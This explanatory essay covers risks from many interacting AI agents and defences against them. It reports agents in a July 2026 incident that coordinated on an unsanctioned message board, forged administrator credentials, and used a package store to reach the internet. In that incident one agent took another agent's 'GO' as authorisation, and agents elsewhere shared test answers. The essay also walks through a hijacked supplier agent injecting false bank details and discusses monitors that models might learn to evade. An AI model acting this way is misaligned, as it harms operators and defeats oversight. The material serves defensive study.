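The lake, the marketplace of restaurants and the towns with rising crime were all simulated societies. Such simulations can reveal mechanisms that nobody thought to look for, and they let researchers change one condition at a time. For example, when researchers added a scripted saboteur to a group that had always preserved its lake, they could attribute the collapse that followed to the saboteur with some confidence.

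Simulations are much worse at estimating how often something will happen. When the outcome being measured is for the whole society, a run with thousands of agents still counts as one trial. The song experiment used 11,520 agents per model in groups that could see earlier choices, but these formed only 16 worlds. If none of 16 such worlds collapsed, the true rate of collapse could still be as high as 17%. The agents may also act as if they are in a game, which could make them more reckless or more careful than they would be with a real town. The designers also choose which agents to include, so a simulated market contains only the kinds of fraud that somebody programmed or that the agents happen to invent.

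Starting from records of real use can make simulations more realistic. OpenAI uses recent conversations to predict how often a new model will misbehave, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines this method with fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. The method is harder to apply when the other party is an agent. The supplier's recorded reply answers what the old purchasing agent wrote, so it no longer fits once the new agent writes something different.

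Reid and colleagues advised companies in 2025 to test in stages, starting with simulation and gradually allowing more exposure to real harm, while also studying data from actual use. The manufacturer could simulate purchases first, then let its agent buy spare parts worth $50, then pumps. Early stages limit the damage from a failure, but the failure may not show up in them, because a dishonest supplier has little reason to cheat on a $50 order if it is waiting for a larger one.

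### Fault injection and joint exercises

Fault injection means breaking something on purpose to see what happens. Netflix made the practice famous with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers were available to respond. The manufacturer could do the same with information by giving its purchasing agent a false delivery date in a test system. It would then record how many agents repeated the date, how long passed before one of them questioned it, and whether a correction reached every copy.

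Engineers can study rare failures by injecting faults deliberately. Suppose a false date appears once in 10,000 orders and spreads through the company half the time. A test with 3,000 ordinary orders would probably contain no false date at all, while a test with 100 planted false dates would show the spread about 50 times. The second test wouldn't show how often false dates occur, however, and engineers can inject only faults they have imagined. In a live system, an injected fault can also do real damage, and the manufacturer has no right to inject one into its supplier's systems.

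With the supplier's consent, the two companies could run a joint exercise. Power companies in North America already practice responding to attacks and blackouts together every two years, in an exercise called GridEx. An exercise for agents could connect test copies of several companies' agents, hijack one of them and see whether the others stop dealing with it. It would also show practical problems between the companies. For example, a supplier's only emergency contact might be another agent, or two water companies might both plan to call the same repair firm.

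Joint exercises include only the organisations that agree to take part, which leaves out fraudsters and strangers on the web. Staff know that an exercise is under way, and the agents may well guess this too. An exercise every two years also can't keep up with agents that change every month.

### The comparison with aviation and software networks

Nobody has tested every combination of aircraft, crew and weather, but flying is very safe. American rules require any failure that would destroy an airliner to be extremely improbable, which regulators take to mean about once in a billion flight hours. By the arithmetic above, demonstrating this with one aircraft would take about 340,000 years of flying without such a failure. Engineers instead rely on backup systems, analysis of how each part can fail and decades of experience. A system can therefore be safe without exhaustive testing, and the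 obstacles described here do not prove that agents must be dangerous. But aviation's safety depends on several conditions that agents often lack.

Interactions between aircraft are easier to predict than those between AI agents, partly because aircraft change slowly and regulators approve significant changes. Air traffic controllers also keep aircraft apart, so few of them can affect one another at any moment, while an agent on the web can receive a message from anyone. Airlines share rules for what to do when their aircraft meet, and some of those rules were learned from disasters. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. Both had equipment that coordinates which aircraft should climb and which should descend. The equipment signalled one crew to climb, but an air traffic controller told them to descend, and they followed the controller's instruction into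 the path of the other aircraft. Investigators had recordings from both aircraft and the control centre, and international rules now make clear that pilots should follow the equipment. Agents from unrelated companies have no common authority that could collect all the records and change the rules for everyone.

Large software networks are a closer comparison because they change every day and face constant attacks. Their engineers limit the damage by using narrow protocols, in which a machine can send only certain kinds of message, and by releasing updates to a few machines first. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to all its customers at once, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Both precautions are harder to apply to agents. Agents communicate in free text, which removes much of the protection of a narrow protocol. A company can stage its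 own updates but not those of the companies it deals with, and restoring an earlier version of the purchasing agent does not cancel the orders that the newer version has placed.

Agents are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because testers can easily copy them. A researcher can save a simulated negotiation at any point and rerun it 3,000 times with a single message changed, whereas an airline cannot rerun a near miss. Copying helps most inside one company, which can also freeze the versions it uses, limit which agents contact one another and keep every log. It helps less when the manufacturer deals with a regular supplier, who may agree to lend a test copy of its agent, and very little when the manufacturer's agent buys from a stranger.

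## What limits the damage and who can apply it

Because tests will miss some failures, operators also need measures that stop a failure partway or limit the damage. Suppose an attacker hijacks the agent of a supplier that the manufacturer has used for years. The hijacked agent messages the manufacturer's purchasing agent to say that the supplier has changed banks. The message asks the purchasing agent to update the payment details, send $20,000 for 500 pumps today to keep the 3 March delivery date, and forward the notice to the manufacturer's other purchasing agents. The sender has valid credentials and a clean record, and an honest supplier might send much the same message.

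### Before contact: knowing who runs the agent

A supplier can give its agent a secret cryptographic key for signing messages. Anyone can check a signature, but only a holder of the key can produce one, and a certificate from a trusted issuer links the key to a named company. Signatures would stop an impostor like the researcher who fooled the agent Ash by copying its owner's display name. The hijacked agent could still send the request for $20,000, because it signs with the supplier's real key, but the manufacturer would know which company to phone and later hold responsible.

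Payment companies have started to build identity systems for agents. Reid and colleagues describe Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets the shop, its bank and the cardholder's bank recognise that an agent made a purchase. Most of the web has no such system. On Moltbook, security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 agents each.

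In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. For example, if a purchasing agent chooses suppliers by their ratings, a fraudster with 200 accounts can outvote 150 honest customers. Linking each account to a verified person or company would reduce the fraudster's 200 votes to one. However, identity checks cost money, are hard to carry out at scale and require honest users to give up some privacy.

Agents can also take control of the identity system. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how agents in the July 2026 attack read the signing key of the company's package store and used it to forge an administrator's credential, which the store accepted. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

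Cancelling a stolen credential is difficult too, because no central body can notify everyone who might rely on it. Issuers therefore make credentials expire quickly. If they last 24 hours and the supplier discovers the hijacking after one hour, other companies may keep trusting its agent for another 23. Shorter lifetimes reduce this risk, but an agent that runs for weeks must then keep renewing its credentials.

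### At contact: limiting what a message can do

The manufacturer could accept quotes only on a form with fields for the product, quantity, price and delivery date. The form would have no field for a request to change bank details or forward a notice. Forms also make missing information easier to see. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a booking agent receives a vague note, assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. With a form, the agent would notice the blank departure field and ask.

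Reid and colleagues count structured messages among the most effective technical measures available, and cite GitHub engineers who blamed failures between agents on missing structure rather than weak models. But a structured message can still contain false information, such as the supplier's original mistake about 500 pumps. Two companies can still interpret "delivery date" differently, one as the day the pumps leave and the other as the day they arrive. Requiring a fixed structure also removes some of the flexibility that makes language-model agents useful.

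When an agent has to read free text, the manufacturer can divide the work between two agents. One has no permissions and extracts the facts from the message, and the other acts on those facts. An instruction hidden in the text then reaches an agent that cannot send money. The false bank details may still get through, because they look like facts.

#### What developers tell their models about other agents

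OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on whose instructions their models should follow. In the October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The supplier's agent is none of these, so its request for payment has no authority of its own. The new version also explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. Using that context requires judgement, because attackers can plant text in an agent's memory, as they did with Ash.

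*On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes the spec's first version, from 2024, which already told models to treat instructions in quoted text, attached files and tool outputs as information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the latest version similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice. He criticised many of its new examples for having obvious answers, which gives a model little help with difficult cases, such as a notice about new bank details from a known supplier.

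The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, tells Claude to treat instructions as information unless they come from Anthropic, the business deploying Claude or the user. Claude should be courteous to another party's agent but need not obey it. If an agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone gave the approval.

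These documents describe what the companies are aiming for. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call OpenAI's Spec a "north star" that the company keeps adjusting its systems towards. One agent in the Hugging Face attack fell well short of it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on the company's servers, noting that its task did not cover real infrastructure. A second agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent accepted this as authorisation and continued, although the second agent had no authority to give it.

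OpenAI concluded that its agents were not careful enough about whom they worked with. In August 2026 it was building training exercises to teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions and keep to their original task when they meet persuasive agents or find exposed passwords. It was also rewarding models for stopping safely or asking for help when a task is broken, which could remove one of the main reasons agents went looking for the message board.

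#### The cost of distrust

OpenAI still trains its agents to divide up work through an official tool, and its technical report does not treat communication between agents as a problem in itself. According to *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* (Kovacs, 2026), the new training targets instructions that arrive outside sanctioned channels. Distinguishing between sanctioned and unsanctioned channels is useful inside one company, but it helps less with the supplier's agent, which is outside the manufacturer's organisation and uses the channel that the two companies agreed on.

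A filter for hostile requests will also block some genuine ones. Suppose that 20 out of 10,000 requests are hostile, and that the filter catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will block 18 hostile requests and about 200 genuine ones, so staff who review the blocked requests will find about 11 genuine ones for every hostile one. They may soon start approving requests without reading them closely.

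A blanket rule of distrust would also have made Mira ignore Doug's warning about manipulation. An agent could respond more readily to warnings than to requests for action, since delaying an order usually does less harm than sending money to a thief. But an attacker who wanted to disrupt the manufacturer could then send false warnings.

### At the point of action: permissions and approval

If the purchasing agent believes the message, its permissions limit what it can do. The manufacturer can let the agent place orders but not change bank details, and can require an employee to confirm any change by phoning a number already on file. The manufacturer can also replace sensitive data with placeholders. The agent would see "Quote B" instead of a rival supplier's price, and a separate program would fill in the real figure only for recipients allowed to see it.

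An agent that delegates to another should pass on only the authority needed for that job. The agent that acts should also check immediately beforehand that it still has approval. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that lets its agent spend up to $20,000, then realises it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. The agent checked its limit only when negotiations began several days earlier, so it agrees to a price above the new limit.

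The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, argues that companies should enforce such limits outside the model, because nobody can list everything a model might try. But an agent may still get around a limit through another system it can use. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they could use the package store, which had it. Since the incident, OpenAI has been closing such indirect routes and running risky code in more isolated environments.

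OpenAI also tested a system in which a second model reviews risky actions before an agent takes them. In preliminary experiments on records of the incident, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. The agents in those records had acted without a reviewer, and agents that knew about one might have tried to get around it.

Human approval is slower. If 100 purchasing agents each send 30 requests a day, and each request takes two minutes to check, the manufacturer needs 100 hours of staff time a day. Checking only the riskiest 2% takes two hours, but attackers can design requests that fall outside that group. If payments under $1,000 need no approval, a hijacked supplier's agent could ask 22 purchasing agents for $900 each and collect $19,800. Limiting each agent's payments would not prevent this, so the manufacturer could limit the total that all its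 agents pay to any new account.

#### Why the checks should differ

OpenAI now recommends several overlapping, independent controls for each security goal. Three independent checks that each miss 10% of fraudulent requests would together miss only one in 1,000, but that benefit can disappear if all three run on the same model and make the same mistakes.

Using models from different developers can make errors less likely to coincide, but it only partly solves the problem. Reid and colleagues point out that the AI Village agents already came from several companies when they spent days looking for the imaginary mailing list. Mixing models also adds behaviour that staff have not seen before, since the models may misunderstand each other, as the cars with different traffic rules did. A human phone call or a fixed rule in the payment software is a more independent check than another language model.

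### During spread: tracing, slowing and stopping

Suppose the purchasing agent has accepted the new bank details and forwarded the notice. The manufacturer needs to find every copy of those details. Security engineers use a technique called taint tracing, which labels each piece of data with its origin and keeps the label on it through every later step. The new account number would keep the label "supplier's agent, unconfirmed" in the finance system and in other agents' notes. Once the supplier reports the hijacking, staff could search for the label and freeze everything that has it.

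Agents have to keep the label through every summary and rewrite, which is difficult when they work in free text. Labels can also become too common to be useful. If an agent marks everything it writes after reading one outside message, most of the company's records will soon carry a warning. Tracing data after it leaves the company depends on other companies keeping compatible records. Reid and colleagues suggest a shared log in which each company signs the entries for its own agents. A signature would show who made an entry and expose later changes, but it wouldn't prove that the entry was true.

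Rate limits give people more time to stop a hijacked agent. If each hijacked agent contacts two others an hour and each contact succeeds 20% of the time, it hijacks an average of 0.4 agents an hour. Staff then have to stop hijacked agents within an average of two and a half hours to keep the reproduction number below 1. A limit of one contact an hour gives them five hours. Rate limits also slow honest agents, and they do little against an attack that needs only one payment.

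An automatic halt, often called a circuit breaker, stops activity when a measurement crosses a threshold. The five-second pause in the Flash Crash was one example. A marketplace could suspend payments if 20 buyers changed the same supplier's bank details within an hour. Reid and colleagues advise keeping such thresholds secret, because agents could otherwise stay just below them. A halt interrupts legitimate business, so an attacker might set one off deliberately.

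#### OpenAI's new alarms

OpenAI had software that checked agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. The company calculates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind, so the result doesn't show how well the software would detect something new.

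OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with access to tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Agents on the July message board posted almost 400 messages an hour in its first three hours, so agents could do a lot before staff pause them. The company is working on shutdowns that need no human response.

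This kind of monitoring works only while agents' written reasoning shows what they are doing. If developers reward models for reasoning that looks innocent to the monitor, the models may learn to hide their plans while still carrying them out. Reid and colleagues therefore advise keeping the monitor's scores out of training.

In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, METR's Ajeya Cotra calls it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments, because agents with the same motives will be much better at finding gaps in six months.

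### Afterwards: undoing, shutting down and reporting

The manufacturer can restore its supplier records from a backup, but that won't recover the $20,000. A waiting period before payments become final would give staff time to cancel them, though honest suppliers would wait longer for their money.

The right to cancel a transaction has to be in place before a mistake happens. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, led trading programs to buy from the company B2C2 at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. Singapore's highest court ruled in 2020 that the reversal broke Quoine's contract with B2C2, because the terms made completed trades irreversible.

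Stopping the hijacked agents can be difficult. If the purchasing agent has started sub-agents to contact other suppliers, switching it off may leave them running. Its software should pass the shutdown order to every sub-agent, and each sub-agent should have an expiry time in case the order never arrives. OpenAI began stopping the tests soon after the alert on 19 July, and staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the internal family of models. On 29 July, they found another version still in use.

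The supplier could then warn its other customers. But companies have reasons to keep quiet, such as embarrassment and the risk of a lawsuit. Reid and colleagues found that public databases mostly contain incidents that had already become news. Near misses, from which other companies could learn the most, usually stay private. OpenAI has begun publishing incident reports under a new disclosure framework, starting with six more cases (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

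Techzine's *AI model development needs a security fix, but how?* describes how AI agents used a German website, DseWiki, as a bulletin board for sharing test answers. This became public only months later, and earlier reporting might have helped others recognise the pattern.

Other safeguards can hinder an investigation. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the July attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked them, the Cloud Security Alliance reports. The filters could not distinguish people studying malicious code from people planning to use it. A company may therefore need to arrange access to a suitable model before an incident.

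### Who can act, and where nobody can

The manufacturer can apply most of these measures to its own agents. Its power over everyone else's agents depends on which of the three governance settings it is in.

| Measure | Inside one company | Under shared rules | On the open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | The company issues it | The platform or agreement can require it | Voluntary, with no widely trusted issuer |
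| Structured messages | The company sets the format | The platform can reject anything else | Each operator controls only what its agent accepts |
| Permissions and approval | The company | Each operator, for its own agents | Each operator, for its own agents |
| Halting a spread | The company can stop every agent | The platform can suspend members | Nobody can stop them all |
| Undoing an action | The company restores its records | Agreed cancellation periods | The other side's consent, or a court |

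The technical standards for identifying agents on the open web already exist, but no institution has taken on the job of getting them widely used. Reid and colleagues compare the missing institution to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that made secure web connections nearly universal by issuing free certificates automatically. There is also no organisation that can halt a failure across several platforms, and it is unclear whether a company that tried would be legally protected from claims by the businesses it interrupted.

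A company can still limit its own exposure. The manufacturer might cap its agent's spending with a stranger at $500, or let it only collect quotes for a person to review. These limits protect the manufacturer but not others who deal with the same hijacked agent. Cotra wants rules that apply to every developer, which would also keep careful companies from losing business to careless ones.

### Official guidance

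In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises organisations to limit an agent's powers in advance, keep people accountable, apply technical controls and inform users. Later that year, Australia's Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*.

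Reid and colleagues list both among guidance for organisations governing individual agents. They treat governing individual agents as the foundation for controlling groups of them. They also draw on the Singapore framework for measures that apply between agents, including taint tracing and mapping where data crosses borders. Such guidance can help the manufacturer secure its purchasing agent, but it can't make an unknown supplier do the same.

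### Who pays when several operators are involved

The manufacturer would probably have to honour an order that its agent placed by mistake. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares.

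A contract may be invalid if one side knew that the other was making a serious error, but this is harder to judge between two agents because it isn't obvious what an agent "knows". In the Quoine case, the court looked at what the programmer had known when writing the trading software, since the program only followed its instructions. That approach is difficult to apply to a language model, because nobody wrote down in advance how it would respond to each offer.

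The $20,000 theft has a close precedent in email fraud. A hacker broke into a car dealer's email account and sent false bank details to a second dealer, which was buying 20 cars and paid the hacker about $736,000. In 2018 a US appeals court sent the case back for a trial on which dealer had been better placed to prevent the loss. A court using the same approach might ask why the supplier's agent was so easy to hijack, and why the manufacturer paid without phoning the supplier to check.

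The companies that built the two agents and the models they run on may also share responsibility. Suppose a court holds the supplier and its software provider equally to blame for the manufacturer's $20,000 loss, and the supplier is bankrupt. The manufacturer can recover $10,000 from the software provider if each company is liable only for its own share, or all $20,000 if they are jointly liable. Contracts between the companies may limit these claims, and proving the claims would require records that each company holds separately.

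The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes companies jointly liable when several are responsible for the same damage. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it compensates only individuals, for harm such as injury or damage to private property. People who fell ill because the waterworks failed might have a claim against the makers of a defective agent. The manufacturer that lost $20,000 would have to rely on other laws to recover it.

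Courts have had few chances to settle such questions for AI agents. Techzine found no sign of a lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach, even though OpenAI controlled all the attacking agents and the victim could identify the company. Suing over the million home agents that overloaded the power grid would be much harder, because each agent contributed very little to the overload and its operator may have done nothing wrong.

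## Whether many agents check one another or fail together

How much damage a failing agent causes depends partly on how many other agents there are and how similar they are, which no single operator decides. Some researchers expect a large, varied population of agents to catch most of its own failures, while others expect many of the agents to fail at the same time.

### The case for safety in numbers

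Suppose the manufacturer requires five agents to approve any payment to a new account, and an attacker has a 10% chance of hijacking each agent this year. The attacker has to hijack all five to steal anything. If the hijackings are independent, the chance of that is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

Agents run by different operators can protect people in a similar way. If one supplier's agent starts misreporting its stock, buyers can go elsewhere, so no single failure determines the outcome for everyone. Faithful agents can refuse bad requests and warn others, as Doug warned Mira. Defenders can also run their own agents. A bank, for example, could have thousands checking invoices around the clock.

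Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a political version of this argument in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants developers to speed up work on technologies that favour defence over attack, so that people can stay safe without giving one company or government control over everyone else.

The most detailed version of the idea that agents can check one another comes from Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler argues that people can get reliable answers from AI systems they don't trust, including systems more capable than any human, by arranging them so that joint deception is hard. In the updated version, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, some models compete to propose plans and others compete to find faults in them. Any one of these critics might expose a deception.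 People choose a plan, specialised agents carry it out in small steps, and separate systems report to people on the results. Designers also restrict which parts can communicate, and they use fixed models that don't remember earlier rounds, which makes it hard for the models to help one another in return for later help.

Drexler expects collusion to be harder among many participants that differ from one another. The pricing experiments described earlier partly support this. Prices came close to the competitive level with five sellers, and unequal access to data also lowered them. But pairing a large model with a small one barely lowered prices, so not every difference between agents disrupts collusion.

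Drexler rejects, as a general claim, the common objection that highly capable systems would find a way to collude against people whatever the design, because the designer controls what each system knows and whom it can reach. His design protects the people who use it, but he accepts that incompetent or malicious people could still build something dangerous without it, and that safety therefore also requires a stable defence against them.

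### The case against

The five payment agents are much less reassuring if any one of them can make a payment alone, or if they all run on the same model and one trick works on all of them.

| | Hijackings are independent | One trick hijacks all five or none |
|---|---|---|
| A theft needs all five agents | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| A theft needs any one agent | 41% | 10% |

Extra agents make the manufacturer safer only when a theft requires hijacking all of them and their weaknesses differ. When hijacking one agent is enough, five agents with different weaknesses give the attacker five chances. Five identical agents make a theft less likely in that case, but a successful attacker controls all five. The average number of hijacked agents is 0.5 in every case, so identical agents are hijacked less often, but more of them are hijacked at once.

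Rare large failures are worse than frequent small ones when damage grows faster than the number of agents that fail. In the market example, seven careless sellers out of 100 were enough to start a runaway fall. If each agent has a 2% chance of going wrong in a given month and the failures are independent, seven or more will go wrong in the same month about 0.4% of the time. If the agents always fail together, all 100 will go wrong in 2% of months.

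A delayed warning can also let an attack spread widely, even if the warning spreads faster than the attack. Suppose the number of hijacked agents doubles every hour, starting from one, while the number of warned agents doubles every half hour, also starting from one. If the warning starts two hours after the attack, the two numbers are equal four hours into the attack, at 16 agents each. If it starts five hours after the attack, they are equal at ten hours, at 1,024 agents each. Waiting three more hours to send the warning therefore makes the outbreak 64 times as large by the time the warning catches up.

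Finally, operators have little reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits others. Suppose a $2,000 check would save the manufacturer $500 in expected losses and its customers and suppliers $6,000. The check is worth buying for the group, but the manufacturer loses $1,500 if it pays alone, and a competitor that skips the check has lower costs.

### Groups that can do more than any member

A group of agents may also become much more capable than any of its members, as Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, could first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each lack general ability but have complementary skills. Most safety research assumes instead that AGI will arrive as a single system.

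Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. One agent divides up the work, a second finds company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth runs the calculations. None of them could produce the report alone. The researchers expect economics to favour such arrangements, because a cheap specialist is good enough for most jobs and common standards make it easy for agents to find and hire one another. If connecting agents remains expensive, they expect the network to stay sparse and the risk to come later.

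Safety tests of individual agents can miss what the agents could do as a group. Suppose a dangerous project needs ten skills, and five agents each have a different two. Each agent would fail a test of whether it could complete the project, and its developer could truthfully report that it was incapable of it, but the group might still succeed. Tomašev and colleagues warn that nobody may notice when a network gains such an ability, especially if a better coordinating program suddenly lets existing agents combine their skills. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

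Drexler had also expected very advanced abilities to come from many specialised services, and Tomašev and colleagues cite his work as a precedent. The main difference is that Drexler's designers decide what each part can see and do, while a patchwork could form without a designer. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that copies of one model can coordinate well because their aims conflict less, whereas Drexler lists similarity between systems as one of the conditions that make collusion easier.

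The July 2026 message board had some features of a patchwork, including a coordinator that assigned work. But nearly all its agents ran on the same model, so they mostly combined effort and discoveries, not different skills. The incident shows that agents can organise themselves without a designer, but it is weak evidence that specialists would combine into something generally intelligent.

Tomašev and colleagues propose letting agents trade in controlled markets that are cut off from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data through approved gateways, and people would check their outputs before they affected anything real. OpenAI's package store was also a controlled gateway, and agents used it to reach the internet. The proposal therefore adds three more layers of protection: safer individual agents, monitoring and regulation. Tomašev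 and colleagues expect the layers to work together if their failures are largely uncorrelated, so the proposal relies on independence as much as the five payment agents do. It is also meant for future networks of agents, and applying it fully today would mean taking shopping agents off the open web.

### How independent the agents are

Consumer agents are already highly concentrated. In Forter's November data, Muse placed 53% of agent orders, and the top three products together placed 90%. Economists often measure concentration by summing the squares of each product's share. Three equal products would score 0.33. Forter's figures give at least 0.35 however the other two leading products split their 37%, so these agents are no more varied than three equal products would be. There could be fewer underlying models than products, if products share one, or more, if a product uses several.

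The leaderboard study found that different models also make some of the same mistakes, which weakens the argument that more reviewers mean fewer errors. The classic form of that argument is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If voters decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as an open problem the question of when a similar result holds for agents that work in sequence, delegate to one another or debate.

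The available evidence suggests that agents are more likely to fail together than to check one another, at least among the agents that ordinary people use. A company can reduce this risk by choosing different kinds of checks, but it cannot make the agents outside the company more varied.

### Whether attack or defence is cheaper

Similar agents can be easier for defenders to fix. If a trick works on every copy of a model, one fix by the developer can protect every copy, whereas 20 different models might need fixes from 20 developers. Much depends on whether the developer finds the weakness before attackers do. If a model has 100 hidden weaknesses and its developer finds them nine times as fast as attackers do, attackers will still find about ten of them first. The developer's fix also doesn't protect agents whose operators keep running the old version.

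Experiments support both sides. Four design changes to the six-agent system described earlier prevented most of the injection attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, which suggests that fairly simple defences can achieve a lot. But about 4% still got through, which is enough for an attacker who can try thousands of times at little cost. The dispute is about what attack and defence cost, and these experiments don't settle it because they measured only how often attacks succeed.

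The answer probably depends on the kind of harm. A bank can make theft much harder, with modest drawbacks, by delaying payments to new accounts. No similar measure protects a reputation from a false accusation like Ash's, which alarmed its recipients within minutes.

### Whether bad agents coordinate better than good ones

The July incident is a test of sorts for Drexler's list, although OpenAI had not built anything like his design.

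| What makes collusion easier, according to Drexler | Was it present in July 2026? |
|---|---|
| Few participants | No, about 1,200 agents used the message board |
| Success without everyone's cooperation | Yes, one agent's refusal did not stop the attack |
| Similar participants | Yes, about 95% ran on one model |
| Free communication | Yes, through a channel OpenAI had not intended |
| Repeated dealings in which actions are visible | Yes, on a shared board over several days |

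Having many agents did not stop them from cooperating when the other four conditions were in place. A supporter of Drexler could reply that OpenAI left out what his design depends on. No agent had the job of criticising the others, and none had an obvious way to reach a person. That seems right, but the omission also shows how easily a company can create the dangerous conditions by accident.

The operators of honest agents can sign contracts and enforce them in court, an advantage that members of a criminal scheme lack. Enforced contracts sharply raised cooperation in the experiments with classic games. However, copies of one model with the same goal may not need a contract to cooperate. Honest agents often work for competitors that keep their security failures private, and they have good reason to distrust messages from strangers, including genuine warnings.

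### How experts rate the risk

The largest recent survey to cover these risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

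Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and 109 of the 272 claimed expertise in multi-agent risks, which the study defines broadly to include conflict, collusion, cascading failures and new security weaknesses. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, once assuming that companies and governments would add no new safeguards and once assuming that they would make practical, cost-effective efforts.

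Experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without new safeguards. With safeguards, all 24 still had at least a 5% chance, and five stayed above 10%. Multi-agent risks were not among those five, so their average estimate with safeguards was between 5% and 10%. They were also not among the five most severe risks without safeguards, where dangerous capabilities ranked highest at 21.5%.

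The percentages in this study cover catastrophes that cause more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. A market crash caused by trading agents could count even if nobody died. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) summed up the top risks as a 20% chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do enough harm to kill millions of people, which is narrower than what the experts rated. Saeri and colleagues caution that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The estimates are better used to compare risks than to predict how often catastrophes will happen.

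Axios published its article the week after news of the Hugging Face breach, but the experts had given their final ratings eight months earlier. The second *International AI Safety Report* also predates the breach. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published it in February with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It covers failures among interacting agents under reliability and has a separate section on loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Bengio and colleagues found that systems in use did not consistently show the abilities this would require. In laboratory tests, systems that did show them usually failed in basic ways or were caught.

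They also wrote that agents could not yet work alone for long periods, because they lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to obstacles. Five months later, hundreds of agents kept up an attack for three days. The message board may have helped them overcome those weaknesses, since an agent that got stuck could pass its notes to another. Assessments of agents working alone were therefore already a poor guide to what a group could do. The attack came from an internal test with some safeguards off, so it doesn't show that agents in ordinary products would do the same.

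### A separate risk or a multiplier of others

One expert in the Delphi study called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own" and thought existing remedies would cover the main dangers. Better tools for understanding models would help if agents invented a private language, and controls on individual systems would help against coordinated cyberattacks. Another expert feared that society would come to depend on millions of interacting agents and then be unable to switch them off to find out what had gone wrong. Gradient Institute (2025) likewise argued that connecting agents transforms the risks of AI rather than just adding to them.

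The catalyst view fits errors, hijacking and misconduct well, but leaves out harms that come from how agents' goals and actions combine. If every agent were competent, faithful to a well-meaning operator and impossible to hijack, there would be no misread stock list, false bank details or July attack. But the lake could still run out of fish, the price of pumps could still stay at $45, drivers who learned different rules could still block an ambulance, and a million cars could still start charging at 6 p.m.

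The two groups of harms call for different policies. Where interaction multiplies an existing risk, making individual agents safer is still the best first step, but regulators should consider an agent's failure rate together with the number of other agents it can affect. A 2% chance of passing on an attack is tolerable for an agent with ten contacts but dangerous for one with 100. Developers can also limit how far a fault can spread. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Anthropic's framework for managed agents, which limits how many times agents can delegate in a chain and how many can run at once. If each agent can start five others, three levels of delegation produce up to 156 agents, including the first, while two levels produce up to 31.

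Some harms would remain even if every agent were perfect. Preventing them requires rules such as catch limits, competition law or staggered charging times, which govern what the agents share. AI developers can't set most of these rules. The Singapore document, published a month after the July incident, similarly concludes that compounding failures across many agents require measures no party can carry out alone.

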